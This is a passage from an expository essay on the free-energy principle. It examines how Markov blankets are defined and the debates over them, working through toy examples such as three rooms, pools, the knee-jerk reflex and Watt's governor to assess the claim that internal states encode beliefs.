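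*C*ηs is the influence of the sensory variable on the outside, *C*μs is its influence on the inside, and the other two are the same influences for the active variable. Each product therefore combines one boundary variable's effects on both sides. For example, a bacterium's flagellum stirs the water outside as it turns and also uses up fuel inside. An exact blanket exists only if the two products cancel or each contains a zero. If the four influences were drawn at random from a continuous range, the products would have no chance of cancelling exactly.

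Both products are zero if influence runs only one way around a loop, from the outside to the senses, the inside, action and back to the outside. They are also zero if the sensory and active variables form two separate layers, so that neither interacts directly with both the inside and the outside. But Aguilera and colleagues find that in general these exceptions hold only when the couplings are weak, because at higher orders the fluctuations travel further around the loop. The blanket still holds under strong coupling if the couplings are perfectly symmetric, as in the rooms.

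The pools are the sensory half of such a circle, and their error grows with the strength of the links. Halving the strength of both links changes the covariance given *b* from −1/24 to −1/288. So the blanket is nearly exact when the outside hardly affects the inside, but then there is also little for the inside to perceive.

The derivation of the free-energy principle that Aguilera and colleagues examined also assumes that there is no circulating flow between the different groups of states. Friston had argued in 2019 that a blanket itself rules out such circulation between internal and external states. Aguilera and colleagues calculate that, to first order, the circulation between two variables is proportional to the difference between their influences on each other. The strict pattern does not let external states directly influence active states, so an active state that changes an external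 state receives no equal influence back, and this produces circulation. The same holds for a sensory state that changes an internal state.

Biehl and colleagues reach a related conclusion without assuming weak coupling. If the strict pattern holds and there is no circulation between the boundary and the states on either side of it, then two groups that don't directly influence each other in one direction can't do so in the other. The outside cannot directly change the active states, so the active states cannot directly change the outside. Likewise, the inside cannot directly change the sensory states, so the sensory states cannot directly change the inside. The four groups then form a chain, from outside to sensory to active to inside. Biehl and colleagues question whether the names "sensory" and "active" still suit the two middle groups.

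According to Aguilera and colleagues, living things depend on unequal influences to keep the inside different from the outside and to regulate the exchange of matter and energy. For this reason, Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, call blankets "highly unusual" in living systems. These results show that one cannot infer a blanket just because a membrane, or anything else, stands between the organism and the world, but they do not rule out that some organisms have steady-state blankets.

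### What the present boundary has forgotten

In *Embracing sensorimotor history*, Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) explain why we should expect the steady-state blanket to fail. An agent and its environment have usually affected each other for a long time, and both carry traces of that history. They therefore share information that the present state of the boundary does not contain.

Suppose two friends agree by telephone to meet on Thursday at noon. An hour after the call, anyone who reads the appointment in one friend's diary can predict what is in the other's. They could not have learned this by examining the telephone line, because it kept no record of the conversation, even though the entire conversation passed through it.

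For example, a boundary variable *b* can influence both sides without being influenced by either, with flows −η + *b*, −*b* and −μ + *b* for η, *b* and μ. With the same noise as before, the covariance of η and μ is 1/2, and it is still 1/4 given the current value of *b*. This remaining covariance comes from earlier values of *b*, and it would be zero given the full history of *b* and the starting values of η and μ.

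This objection matters more for organisms with better memories. If a system's interior keeps no trace of past events for longer than its surface does, the interior can easily be independent of the surroundings given the state of the surface. But when an animal learns where water is, its brain becomes correlated with the landscape, and the state of its eyes and muscles at any one moment does not account for that correlation.

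### Replies

Defenders of the principle have largely accepted the mathematics of Biehl and colleagues' critique. In their 2020 reply to an earlier version of it, Friston and colleagues agree that neither condition generally implies the other. They say that the principle only ever applied to systems that satisfy both, and that early formulations did not make this explicit.

They also describe a family of systems that do satisfy both. Circulation in these systems may link external with sensory states and internal with active states, but it may not cross between the two pairs. This allows for the eardrum, which vibrates with the air, and for the rhythmic nerve circuits that control breathing. They regard Biehl and colleagues' chain as a special case that may be very common where influences have a short range. They treat a bacterium's membrane as sensory and the protein filaments beneath it as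 active.

That answers the charge of inconsistency, but the family is narrow. With one variable of each kind and fixed noise, the strict coupling pattern has twelve free strengths, counting each variable's effect on itself, while the family has only nine adjustable numbers. So a system picked at random from those with this pattern will almost never belong to the family.

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, worked out exactly when missing influences lead to a steady-state blanket. If the inside has no direct influence on the outside in a linear system, the blanket exists if and only if

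$$\sum_{i\neq\eta} Q_{\eta i}H_{i\mu}=0$$

where *Q* is the matrix of circulation from the previous section. In the rooms there is no circulation, so every term is zero. In the pools the two terms are 24/109 and −20/109. They add up to 4/109, and this is the entry *H*ημ that a blanket would need to be zero. Heins and Da Costa agree with Aguilera and colleagues that influence and conditional independence have no straightforward relationship in general.

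But they expect blankets to become likely in large systems. If every variable interacts with only a few others, most entries of *Q* and *H* may be zero, which would make most products in the sum zero too. If two lists of ten numbers each have five non-zero entries in random places, the chance that no two of these entries line up is 1 in 252. If each list has a thousand numbers but still five non-zero entries, the chance is 97.5 per cent. For nonlinear systems they also require locality, meaning that the circulation between two variables depends only on those two. They think this may hold for cells, neurons or animals in a group, which mostly interact with their neighbours.

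Heins and Da Costa acknowledge that all this rests on an assumption about real systems. The pools give some reason to doubt that assumption, because their *Q* has no zeros off the diagonal even though the upper and lower pools do not interact. Also, when interactions are local, the non-zero entries are not in random places. Molecules just outside and just inside a thin membrane both interact with it, so their non-zero entries coincide there. A thicker boundary helps, as it did for Aguilera and colleagues.

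Dalton Sakthivadivel's *Weak Markov blankets in high-dimensional, sparsely-coupled random dynamical systems* (2022) relaxes the requirement itself from exact to approximate independence, which we can expect in large systems with few couplings. This is a sensible way to treat real things, since nobody would say the rooms lack a boundary because of a covariance of 0.003. But it makes having a blanket a matter of degree. Someone then has to decide how much dependence is too much, and any two things that barely affect each other will qualify.

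Of the replies, defining the blanket over paths changes the most. In his doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2023), Da Costa writes that it has become clear that this is the proper way to define the boundary between a thing and everything else. It deals with the shared memories that Virgo, Rosas and Biehl describe, because the record of the boundary includes everything that ever passed through it. It also makes a blanket much easier to establish, because one only has to check that no flow depends on both sides of the boundary and that the fluctuations are independent, without solving for a steady-state density.

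Da Costa hopes to derive the steady-state blanket from the path blanket. Under what he calls the sparse coupling conjecture, a path blanket implies a steady-state blanket in any random system that is nonlinear and has enough dimensions. The conjecture came from simulations, first of a primordial soup and later of coupled chaotic systems. Da Costa cites partial proofs and says that it always holds for a certain class of systems with smooth fluctuations. The pools do not refute the conjecture, since they are linear and have only three dimensions. But they show that the implication needs a proof, and that the proof must rely on the system's nonlinearity and number of dimensions.

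### Which things have a blanket

How many persisting things the free-energy principle covers depends heavily on the definition of a Markov blanket. Pearl's definition covers none of them as they stand, because things and their surroundings influence each other in loops, which his definition does not allow.

The steady-state definition covers fewer things than the phrase "every persisting system" suggests, and it leaves out some of the better candidates for having goals. A stone in a cellar that stays at an even temperature resembles the three rooms. Heat passes equally readily in both directions between neighbouring parts of the stone, and between the stone and the air. When the stone is in equilibrium and only neighbouring parts interact, its outer layer is a steady-state blanket. A bacterium is more like the pools or the telephone line. Its receptors affect its inner chemistry differently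 from how that chemistry affects them, it burns fuel to maintain this asymmetry, and it retains traces of where it has been. If Aguilera and colleagues' results carry over to real cells, an exact blanket is much easier to find around the stone, so an argument that derives goals from steady-state blankets would apply more securely to stones than to bacteria.

If the blanket is defined by coupling, a bacterium again counts as having one, provided the boundary states are chosen carefully. For example, a magnet outside a wooden box can turn a compass needle inside it without changing the wood, so the box is a blanket only if its boundary states also include the magnetic field at its surface.

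This definition also lets in a great deal else. Imagine the air in a room as a grid of points, each with a temperature that depends on its neighbours' temperatures. Mark off any cubic metre and surround it with a shell two points thick. The outer layer of the shell interacts with the outside and the inner layer with the inside, and no point interacts with both. So the strict coupling pattern holds for that cubic metre, as it would for the one next to it, or for a region half in the air and half in the wall. It even holds for the candle flame that Friston excluded, provided that the variables are the temperatures at fixed places. (Whether an observer may choose the variables in this way is part of the dispute about whether the boundary belongs to the system or to the model.)

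If the fluctuations at different points are independent, all these regions have path blankets as well. A region need only last as long as the period under study, so a cubic metre of drifting smoke qualifies for the minute before it disperses. On this definition, the principle covers every persisting thing with a suitable boundary, and also many regions that nobody would call things. Friston and colleagues call such a region a particle only if its most likely internal path also encodes a belief about what lies outside. Because path blankets are so easy to find, it is mainly this requirement that must distinguish particles from arbitrary pieces of the world.

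## Whether the boundary belongs to the system or to the model of it

A cubic metre of air has a path blanket if an observer describes the air by its temperature at fixed points. An observer who followed individual molecules would soon find them scattered all over the room, with no boundary around them. The air is the same in both cases, which suggests that a blanket is a feature of descriptions. But perhaps the air really has many boundaries, and each observer finds some of them. The answer matters because a goal must belong to something, and the free-energy principle uses blankets to identify what it belongs to.

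### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers have been using the name "Markov blanket" for two notions. One, which they call a Pearl blanket, belongs to a model. Someone who has drawn a network of variables uses the blanket of one variable to see which of the others she can ignore when she calculates its probability. In one of their networks, with eighteen hidden variables, she needs only six of the other seventeen, and nobody who does this thinks of those six as a physical boundary.

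A Friston blanket is a boundary in the world, with an agent on the inside that makes inferences about the outside. Bruineberg and colleagues call work with Pearl blankets "inference with a model", because a scientist uses the model to make inferences. They call work with Friston blankets "inference within a model", because one part of the model represents an agent that infers the state of another part.

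They trace the change to Friston's simulated primordial soup. Its particles affect one another by Newtonian and electrochemical forces, though a third of them have no electrochemical effect on the rest. Friston recorded which particles affected which electrochemically at the end of the run. He took the eight most densely connected particles as the internal states and identified their parents, their children and the children's other parents. In a picture of the soup, these form a ring around the eight that looks much like a cell membrane.

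Bruineberg and colleagues find the ring unsurprising because the particles are crowded and the forces have a short range. They object that Friston gave no reason for leaving the Newtonian forces out of his record of connections, and that he decided beforehand how many particles would be internal. Including those forces would have added connections, which might have changed the eight internal particles and the ring around them. In their view, Friston attributed a property of his network to the soup he had drawn it from.

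### The knee-jerk reflex

Their main example is a doctor who taps a patient below the kneecap with a small hammer, so that the leg kicks. The patient can also kick on purpose, and somebody else can move the leg by kicking it. As a network, this is

$$I_d \to H \to S \leftarrow C \leftarrow I_p, \qquad S \to M \leftarrow K$$

The doctor's intention *I*d leads to the hammer blow *H*, and the patient's intention *I*p leads to a command *C* from the cortex. Either *H* or *C* can make the spinal neurons *S* fire, which produces the movement *M*. *K* is a kick from somebody else.

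Suppose the patient is the agent and the command from the cortex is the internal state. The command's blanket then contains its parent (the patient's intention), its child (the firing of the spinal neurons), and the child's other parent (the doctor's hammer). The hammer is therefore part of the patient's boundary, for the same reason that the street cleaners were part of the blanket for rain. The strict coupling pattern gives the same result, because the spinal neurons respond to both the cortex and the hammer, and under that pattern they cannot respond to both an internal state and an external one.

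If one instead treats the spinal neurons as the internal state, the blanket includes the hammer, the cortex and the kick from somebody else. Bruineberg and colleagues ask whether the spinal neurons would then be a very unusual agent that infers the doctor's intentions from the hammer.

The patient's boundary depends on which variables the network includes. The hammer stretches a muscle, and a sensory nerve carries the signal to the spine, so a network without that nerve could be called too coarse. If the nerve is added, the hammer is no longer part of the patient's boundary. But leaving out the spinal neurons, which is just as legitimate if nobody has measured them, puts the hammer back in the boundary and adds the other person's kick.

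| Network | Blanket of the command from the cortex | Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the spinal neurons | patient's intention, leg movement, hammer, other person's kick | in the blanket |
| As drawn above | patient's intention, spinal neurons, hammer | in the blanket |
| With the sensory nerve | patient's intention, spinal neurons, sensory nerve | outside |

All three networks can be correct about the same leg. A defender might say that the most detailed one shows the real boundary because it includes what the others omit. Bruineberg and colleagues doubt that there is an end to the detail one could add. They quote Michael Anderson's remark that there is always a cause closer to the brain than the last one named, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse or the ions at the last gate.

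However, once the modeller has chosen the variables and the interior, the blanket follows from how the variables depend on one another, and she can be wrong about that. The example shows that the boundary depends on her earlier choices, but it can still be a fact about the leg as she has described it.

### The dilemma

Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that defenders of the principle face a dilemma. They can keep to Pearl blankets, which are mathematically sound and have long been used in statistics. But a Pearl blanket only identifies which variables a scientist can ignore, and that doesn't settle where an organism or a mind ends. Or they can claim that Friston blankets exist in the world. This would settle such questions, but it needs a further premise, for instance that nature itself consists of one particular network of variables. The mathematics does not supply that premise, and the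 success of Pearl blankets in statistics is no evidence for it.

Their evidence that people switch between the two includes a 2019 paper by the philosopher Maxwell Ramstead and others. Ramstead and his co-authors describe their claims about boundaries as "ontological" and say they let biological systems carve out their own boundaries. Later they write of "placing our Markov blanket around Homo sapiens". If researchers can place a blanket around a cell, a person or a species depending on their question, its position reflects what they want to study.

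Philosophers have also drawn opposite conclusions from the same formalism. Hohwy thinks the blanket closes the mind off from the world. Clark replies in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that the Markov property does not pick out a unique or fixed boundary in living things. He thinks this favours the view that minds extend into the body and its surroundings.

### The Markov blanket trick

Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) similarly argue in *The Markov Blanket Trick* that the free-energy principle is just a way to extend Bayesian inference to every subject. The "trick" is to find a Markov blanket around something and then describe its inside as inferring its outside. They add that active inference presupposes successful perception and action instead of explaining them.

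Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, accepts much of this, including that the principle is at its core a modelling method that uses blankets. He disputes what he takes to be their main argument: the principle can describe only systems with a blanket, some interesting systems have none, and so the principle cannot describe those. He grants that the argument is valid but rejects its second premise. He cites Sakthivadivel's work on weak blankets and writes that, in the limit of very large systems, "essentially all systems" have one.

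Ramstead says this work proved the sparse coupling conjecture, which Da Costa still called a conjecture a year later. But even if Ramstead is right, his reply answers only the complaint that blankets are too rare. If nearly every large system has a blanket, researchers can apply the Bayesian description to nearly everything, as Raja and colleagues had already said.

Raja and colleagues also hold that other formalisms would work equally well, such as the principle of maximum entropy, on which a modeller assumes no more than she knows. Ramstead answers that this principle and the free-energy principle are equivalent, and that a model of what a particle believes about a system is also the best model of that system that an outside observer can build from what she knows. This is a surprising claim from a defender of the free-energy principle, because it makes the particle's "beliefs" depend on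 the observer's knowledge. For example, a geologist who measured a stone's temperature more accurately would have to ascribe different beliefs to the stone.

*The emperor has no blanket!* (2022), a commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues, goes further than they do and argues that Friston blankets fail to do what their defenders want, even if one accepts the blankets as a theoretical construct.

### Realists, instrumentalists and those in between

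Bruineberg and colleagues find the literature ambiguous between literalist, realist and instrumentalist readings of the blanket. For a literalist, the blanket is the organism's boundary. A realist can say that the blanket is part of a model and represents a real boundary, perhaps imperfectly. An instrumentalist treats it as a tool for calculation and prediction, and makes no claim about what exists. Bruineberg and colleagues take an instrumentalist view of Pearl blankets.

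Some count the philosopher Mel Andrews among the opponents of realism. In *The Math Is Not the Territory* (2021), Andrews separates a model's mathematical structure from its construal, meaning what scientists take the structure to stand for. Andrews treats the free-energy principle as only a structure, so on this view it makes no sense to ask whether the principle is true of bacteria until somebody has said what its variables refer to. Someone could still add a realist construal for a particular animal, but it would need its own evidence.

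Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, challenge Bruineberg and colleagues from the realist side. Michael Kirchhoff, Julian Kiverstein and Ian Robertson take a more moderate position in *The Literalist Fallacy and the Free Energy Principle*. They accept that models based on the principle do not match real systems feature by feature, but argue that it is a fallacy to infer instrumentalism from this. Scientific models are generally idealized, and realists about science have never required a perfect match. The map of the London Underground, for example, gets most distances wrong but shows the stations in the right order.

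This is a good defence of realism in general, but it leaves open which features of a blanket model are accurate, like the order of the stations, and which are not, like the distances. To answer the question about goals, the model would have to be right about where one owner of goals ends and the next begins. The knee-jerk example suggests that this boundary is among the features that depend most on which variables the modeller chooses.

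### Flames and membranes

Cells also have the flux of molecules for which Friston excluded candle flames. A cell keeps taking in and replacing pieces of its membrane, and the slime mould *Dictyostelium* replaces the whole membrane in an estimated four to ten minutes. If its blanket consisted of particular molecules, the mould would survive losing it several times an hour.

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, think the mistake was to tie blankets to fixed pieces of matter. They place the boundary of a flame travelling along a fuse at the point between the burnt and unburnt parts where the fuse is at its ignition temperature. This point moves and the burning matter keeps changing, but the condition that defines the boundary stays the same.

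Beck and Ramstead argue that the requirement of a fixed blanket was too strict, because it excluded the flame, and also too lax, because it admitted any segment of the fuse, lit or unlit. In a fuse made of a row of 100 grains, where each grain exchanges heat only with its neighbours, 4,850 different stretches have a single grain at each end separating them from the rest. Allowing boundaries to move makes the number vastly larger. They therefore say that one has to "step outside of the logic of the FEP itself" and add a principle for selecting the blankets that belong to things. They choose parsimony, which means that the best way to divide up a system is the one that gives the simplest description of how the whole of it behaves.

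### Finding blankets in data

Their method starts with measurements of many small elements over time, such as the temperature, fuel and oxidizer at 200 places along a simulated fuse. The model has a few hidden variables each for the environment, the boundary and the object, and the environment and the object cannot influence each other directly. At every moment each element is labelled "environment", "boundary" or "object", and its measurements depend only on the hidden variables for that label. An element labelled "environment" must become "boundary" before it can become "object".

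The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the hidden variables, and it also adjusts the equations that connect them. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each system and kept the run with the highest lower bound on the log likelihood of the data, which is also the run with the lowest variational free energy. But this free energy measures how well their model fits the data, and the method works whether or not the fuse minimizes anything.

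The method was tested on four simulated systems, including a burning fuse. On the fuse, it most often labelled the flame as the object and the front and back of the burning zone as its boundary, and the object disappeared when the flame went out. In some runs it labelled the burnt part as the object instead, but these runs scored worse.

Newton's cradle is a row of five hanging balls that pass momentum to one another. An older method with fixed blankets always found one object, centred on the middle ball. The new method most often labelled whichever balls were moving as the object and the resting balls as the environment. In this solution, the boundary existed only briefly, during collisions. In the second most common solution, the resting balls were the boundary, a ball swinging on one side was the object, and a ball swinging on the other side was the environment. Beck and Ramstead point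 out that people also see the cradle both ways.

The Lorenz attractor is a stranger case because the data are the three coordinates of a single point, which circles in one region for a while and then crosses to another. The algorithm labelled the point "object" in the left region, "environment" in the right one and "boundary" while it was crossing. Nobody would say that the point is an object at one time and that object's environment at another, though the labels may be a useful description of a change of phase.

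The last system was a simulated cell that forms from disordered particles. The algorithm found five objects: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. When the membrane grew structures like flagella, it became a different object, and eight particles near the nucleus kept changing from one object to another.

The mathematics also has a problem. Beck and Ramstead argue that the object and the environment are independent given the path of the boundary, because that path then acts as a known force on two separate systems. But their equations let a boundary variable respond to both sides at once. The middle room of the three does this, and the rooms have no path blanket. The algorithm's results therefore meet the condition of no direct coupling, but may not have a path blanket.

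The method relieves the modeller of drawing the boundary by hand and gives her a score for comparing one division with another, but she still decides what to measure, how many hidden variables to allow and how many objects to look for. For the simulated cell, Beck and Ramstead allowed eleven objects and restricted how each could relate to the data, to encourage the algorithm to find objects confined to one place. They also assumed linear dynamics, so the model treats any nonlinear effect as noise, and they warn that this version is not reliable for prediction. They write that good labels are useful for prediction, generalization and data compression, which an instrumentalist could accept, and they do not claim that the labels reveal what really exists.

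### Who has the goals

If every blanket marks an owner of goals, then the fuse contains at least 4,850 owners. Having several owners in one place is not absurd in itself. A bee may be after nectar while its colony is getting ready to swarm, and biologists can study both. But people had reasons to distinguish the bee from the colony before anybody mentioned blankets, and they have no such reasons to single out grains 17 to 43 of an unlit fuse. Bruineberg and colleagues make the same point with half a cell, which also has a blanket.

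Beck and Ramstead note that their equations are symmetric, so the statistics of a boundary describe the environment's response to the object as fully as the object's response to the environment. The strict coupling pattern also stays the same if one swaps internal with external states and sensory with active ones. So if a blanket gives a bacterium goals regarding the pond, it equally gives the pond goals regarding the bacterium. Attributing goals only to the bacterium requires a criterion other than the blanket.

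Parsimony would reduce the number of owners, but which ones it selects depends on the data. Suppose someone has recorded the positions of a horse and its rider for an afternoon. The simplest description of the data probably treats them as one object. If she adds their heart rates, treating them as two may be simpler, but she can't tell from either description whether the horse wanted to jump the fence.

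How much the choice of boundary matters depends on the sense of "goal". If a goal is a tendency, the choice is harmless. Each stretch of a fuse tends towards some temperature, and choosing a stretch just settles which tendency is being described. A target, such as a thermostat's setting, does not depend on where anyone draws the Markov blanket. Drawing it around the thermostat, the thermostat and boiler, or the whole house changes the tendencies inside, but the dial reads 20 in every case, and one has to look at the dial to find the target.

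## From a boundary to beliefs about what lies beyond it

The inside and outside of a thing with a Markov blanket usually vary together, because both interact with the boundary. Proponents of the principle then interpret this correlation as a belief. They say the inside encodes a probability distribution over what lies outside, and changes as if it were inferring the outside from the boundary. The free energy lemma is meant to justify this interpretation, and Millidge and colleagues describe it as perhaps the central postulate of the theory.

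### The free energy lemma

System A, the three rooms in a row, is simple enough to work through by hand. The middle room is the boundary and has temperature *b*. The outside room has temperature η and flow −2η + *b*, and the inside room has temperature μ and flow *b* − 2μ.

Across all the moments when the middle room is at 0.8 degrees, the inside room's temperature is Gaussian with mean 0.4 and variance 1/2, so its most likely value is 0.4. The outside room's temperature has the same distribution. When the middle room is at *b* degrees, both means are *b*/2.

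Each boundary state therefore goes with one most likely internal state and one distribution over external states. In the rooms, no two boundary states share a most likely internal state, so one can leave the boundary out and pair the inside with the outside directly. An inside temperature of 0.4 goes with an outside distribution centred on 0.4, an inside temperature of 1 goes with one centred on 1, and so on. If **μ**(*b*) is the most likely internal state given *b*, the belief it encodes is

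$$q_{\boldsymbol{\mu}(b)}(\eta) = p(\eta \mid b)$$

Friston and colleagues, in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, present this as a stipulation. It does need the pairing to work. If a safe is so well insulated that its interior stays at 15 degrees whatever the temperature of its door, the most likely internal state is always the same and cannot encode different beliefs. Friston and colleagues note that the inside needs more variables than there are sensory states, and that the principle therefore applies to large particles with a complicated interior. (By that count the rooms are too small, but with one boundary variable and one internal variable the pairing still works.)

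Because the belief is the exact posterior by definition, the divergence term in the free energy is zero, and free energy equals surprisal. For the middle and inside rooms together, leaving out a constant, the surprisal is

$$\Im(b,\mu) = \left(\mu - \tfrac{b}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac{b^2}{2}$$

Its gradient with respect to μ is 2μ − *b*, and the inside room's flow is the negative of this gradient. So the inside room's temperature descends surprisal, and also free energy, because the two are the same quantity. In the theory's terms, the inside room infers the outside room's temperature.

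The belief can't give any outside temperature the wrong probability, because by stipulation it consists of the actual frequencies. Unlikely temperatures can still occur. When the middle room is at 0.8 degrees, the outside room is as warm as 1.5 degrees only about one time in seventeen, so the belief gives that a low probability, which is correct even on the occasions when it happens. The woman who gave rain even odds after seeing the wet pavement had a belief that differed from the one Bayes' rule would give, and the stipulation rules out any such difference here.

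### What the outside believes about the inside

The calculation is the same whichever end room we call the inside. When the middle room is at 0.8, the outside room's most likely temperature is 0.4, which corresponds to a distribution for the inside room with mean 0.4 and variance 1/2. The outside room's flow also descends the surprisal of its own temperature and the middle room's. So, for the same reasons, the outside room "believes" that the inside room is at 0.4.

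Friston and colleagues themselves write that one could switch the labels and "tell the same story about external states tracking internal states". They regard this as a form of synchrony, in which each side tracks the other, like two pendulum clocks on the same wall that come to swing in time.

This is a serious difficulty for an account of agency. The blanket does not determine whether the bacterium or the pond has goals. Beliefs in the lemma's sense do not determine it either, because the bacterium and the pond each have beliefs about the other.

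Friston and colleagues distinguish people from other particles by the size of the random fluctuations in a particle's own states. They call a particle precise if these fluctuations are negligible. The internal and active states of a precise particle always follow the most likely path, given what reaches its senses, while the world around it keeps fluctuating. Its internal state therefore always encodes a belief about its surroundings, but the surroundings keep straying from the state that would encode a belief about the particle. Friston and colleagues make the same point in *Path integrals*, where they call particles without fluctuations conservative.

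This asymmetry is real, but I doubt it is the right one. Fluctuations become negligible in large things because they average out. Friston and colleagues use this to explain why a brain can behave predictably although single neurons are noisy, but fluctuations average out in a boulder too. They describe precise particles as things that obey the classical laws of nature, and the Moon does that better than any organism. A bacterium may contain only a few dozen copies of some kinds of molecule, so chance matters a good deal inside it. If a bacterium lives on a boulder, the boulder's average temperature is probably more predictable than the bacterium's chemistry, so by this criterion the boulder would be the better candidate for having beliefs. However, Friston and colleagues claim only that precise particles may be the kind that show lifelike behaviour, and their full classification of particles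 adds other conditions.

### Counterexamples to the original lemma

In the 2013 version of the lemma, the actual internal state encodes the belief, rather than the most likely internal state. Biehl and colleagues proved this version false, even for systems with both the strict coupling pattern and a steady-state blanket.

In one of their linear systems, the active variable fluctuates on its own and pushes the external variable, while the internal variable is isolated from everything. Similarly, a loose rudder might turn a boat without affecting a clock in the cabin. When the active variable has the value *a*, the external variable averages *a*/4. The lemma requires free energy and surprisal to have the same gradient, so the difference between them, which is the divergence of the belief from the exact posterior, must stay constant as *a* changes. But the exact posterior changes with *a*, and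 the belief can't follow it because it depends only on the isolated internal variable, so the divergence changes too.

The lemma holds in some systems, but Biehl and colleagues showed that even there the belief may be very wrong. Their example has four variables in a chain, from external to sensory to active to internal, and each influences its neighbours equally in both directions. When the sensory variable has the value *s*, the external variable has mean *s*/2 and variance 1. If every value of the internal variable encodes the same belief, that the external variable has mean 10 and variance 1, then the divergence does not change with the internal or active variable, and the lemma is satisfied. Yet when *s* is zero, the divergence is 50 nats, and choosing a belief with a mean further from zero can make it arbitrarily large.

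Friston argued in 2013 that the gradients of the divergence must be zero, so the divergence must be at its minimum and the belief must equal the posterior. The example refutes this argument, because a divergence can be 50 nats everywhere and still have zero gradients.

### The reply and what it concedes

In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston and colleagues answer that the lemma can be read in two ways. One can stipulate that the belief is the exact posterior, which makes the divergence zero and the inference exact but leaves unspecified how internal states encode the belief. Or one can choose a particular form for the belief, such as a Gaussian whose mean depends on the internal state. This specifies the encoding, but the belief may no longer match the posterior, and the inference is only approximate.

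They argue that the size of the divergence does not matter as long as it is constant, because adding a constant to surprisal leaves its gradients unchanged. The mathematics is correct, but it means that the dynamics can be read as inference equally well whether the belief is accurate or off by 50 nats. In both ordinary usage and statistics, accuracy is most of what we want from an inference.

They then say that nothing guarantees that the divergence is constant. They conclude that the principle claims that one can always read systems which organize themselves to a steady state as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference", not that such systems minimize variational free energy. This is a considerable concession, since the usual one-sentence summary of the principle is that such systems do.

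The reply also says that Biehl and colleagues overlooked which states encode beliefs in the newer version. These are the expected values of the internal states, given the blanket, rather than the internal states at any given moment. The inference therefore appears only on average. Friston and colleagues compare this with how neuroscientists study a brain's response to a sound, by playing the sound many times and averaging the recordings.

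In the final version of their critique, published after this reply, Biehl and colleagues accept that their counterexamples don't apply to the newer lemma. But they point out that the most likely internal state, given the blanket, is a function of the blanket alone. It is therefore unclear why we should say that the inside, rather than the boundary, encodes the belief. In the rooms, the outside temperature has a variance of 0.75. Reading a thermometer in the middle room reduces this to 0.5, and adding a reading from the inside room reduces it no further. An inside reading alone reduces it only to 0.67, so the middle room is the better guide to the outside temperature.

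### Averages and histories

Aguilera and colleagues argue that the lemma wrongly equates the rate at which a system's average state changes with the average of the rates at which its state changes. The lemma uses an average over all the occasions on which the blanket is in a given state. But how a system is changing also depends on how it reached that blanket state, and the average omits this history.

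In the rooms example, across all the moments when the middle room is at 0.8, the inside room's average rate of change is 0.8 − 2 × 0.4, which is zero. The average is also zero for every other value of *b*. If we had only these averages, we would conclude that the inside room's temperature never changes.

If time is measured in hours and the middle room starts at 0.8 with the other two at 0.4, then an hour later the middle room is on average at 0.38 and the inside room at 0.27. But over all the moments when the middle room is at 0.38, the inside room averages only 0.19. Here it is warmer because it has not had time to catch up with the change in the middle room. Friston and colleagues allow for this delay, writing that when sensory states change, the internal states will look as if they are trying to hit a moving target. However, the lemma defines the belief for the target, which is 0.19,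 and the inside room is at 0.27.

Aguilera and colleagues argue that saying the inference holds only in expectation does not help much. They compare it to saying that a population's actions maximize its fitness on average, which would tell us little about what one animal will do next. Two commentaries defend the lemma. *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) disputes the claim that free-energy gradients are uninformative about linear systems. *Particular flows and attracting sets* (2022) finds in linear examples that the internal flow points towards the most likely internal state as long as there is no circulation between external and blanket states.

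The defenders have a good case when it comes to the rooms, which have no circulation. Suppose the inside room's actual temperature, μ, encodes the belief, as in 2013, and the belief is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1/2. The divergence from the exact posterior is then (μ − *b*/2)². When the inside room is at 0.27 and the middle room at 0.38, the belief is slightly too warm, and the room is cooling. The room's flow is always minus half the free-energy gradient, so it always reduces the error. This is much closer to what people mean by a belief, because it can be wrong and the room's dynamics correct it. But we had to choose the form of the belief, it worked because the rooms are so symmetric, and the same choice gives the outside room equally good beliefs about the inside.

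### The steam-engine governor

Philosophers have often cited the steam engine governor as an example of control without representation, so it is a good test of how much the word "belief" means here. James Watt's governor has two heavy balls on hinged arms, mounted on a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, which partly closes the steam valve and slows the engine.

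Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, recast this governor as active inference. They identify a generative model of the steam engine for the governor and derive equations from it for "perception" and "action" as ways of reducing prediction error.

A simpler governor, with invented numbers, shows how this kind of recasting works. Let *v* be the amount by which the engine exceeds its proper speed, and θ the height of the arms above their usual position. Suppose the arms move at the rate *v* − 2θ, because the engine's speed pushes them up and the weight of the balls pulls them down. Now let θ stand for an estimate of *v*. The model says that the measured speed equals the true one plus an error of variance 1, and that before any measurement the engine is probably running at its proper speed, also with variance 1. Leaving out a constant, the free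 energy is

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}(v-\theta)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$$

The arms move according to *v* − 2θ, which is minus the gradient of *F* with respect to θ. In this description, the movement of the arms counts as perception, and the weight of the balls counts as a prior belief that the engine is running properly. Closing the valve also lowers *F*, by bringing *v* closer to θ, so it counts as action. The arms follow the same equation as the inside room, with the engine's speed in place of the middle room's temperature.

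If a heavy load comes off and the engine runs 6 units too fast for a while, the arms settle at 3. According to this model, the governor believes that the engine is 3 units too fast, a compromise between the evidence and its prior. But another model fits the same motion. Let the estimate of *v* be 2θ, drop the prior, and give the measurement a variance of 2. Then

$$F = \tfrac{1}{4}(v-2\theta)^2$$

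The negative gradient is again *v* − 2θ, but now arms at 3 mean that the governor believes the engine is 6 units too fast. A modeller may prefer the earlier model because it also accounts for the valve. But an engineer could not tell by taking the governor apart whether it had believed 3 or 6.

Baltieri and colleagues conclude that such generative models are implicit descriptions for an observer and need not be representations inside the system. They worry that if almost any system can be described as minimizing prediction error, the description may explain little about cognition. They still think this description is useful as a mathematical tool for building models.

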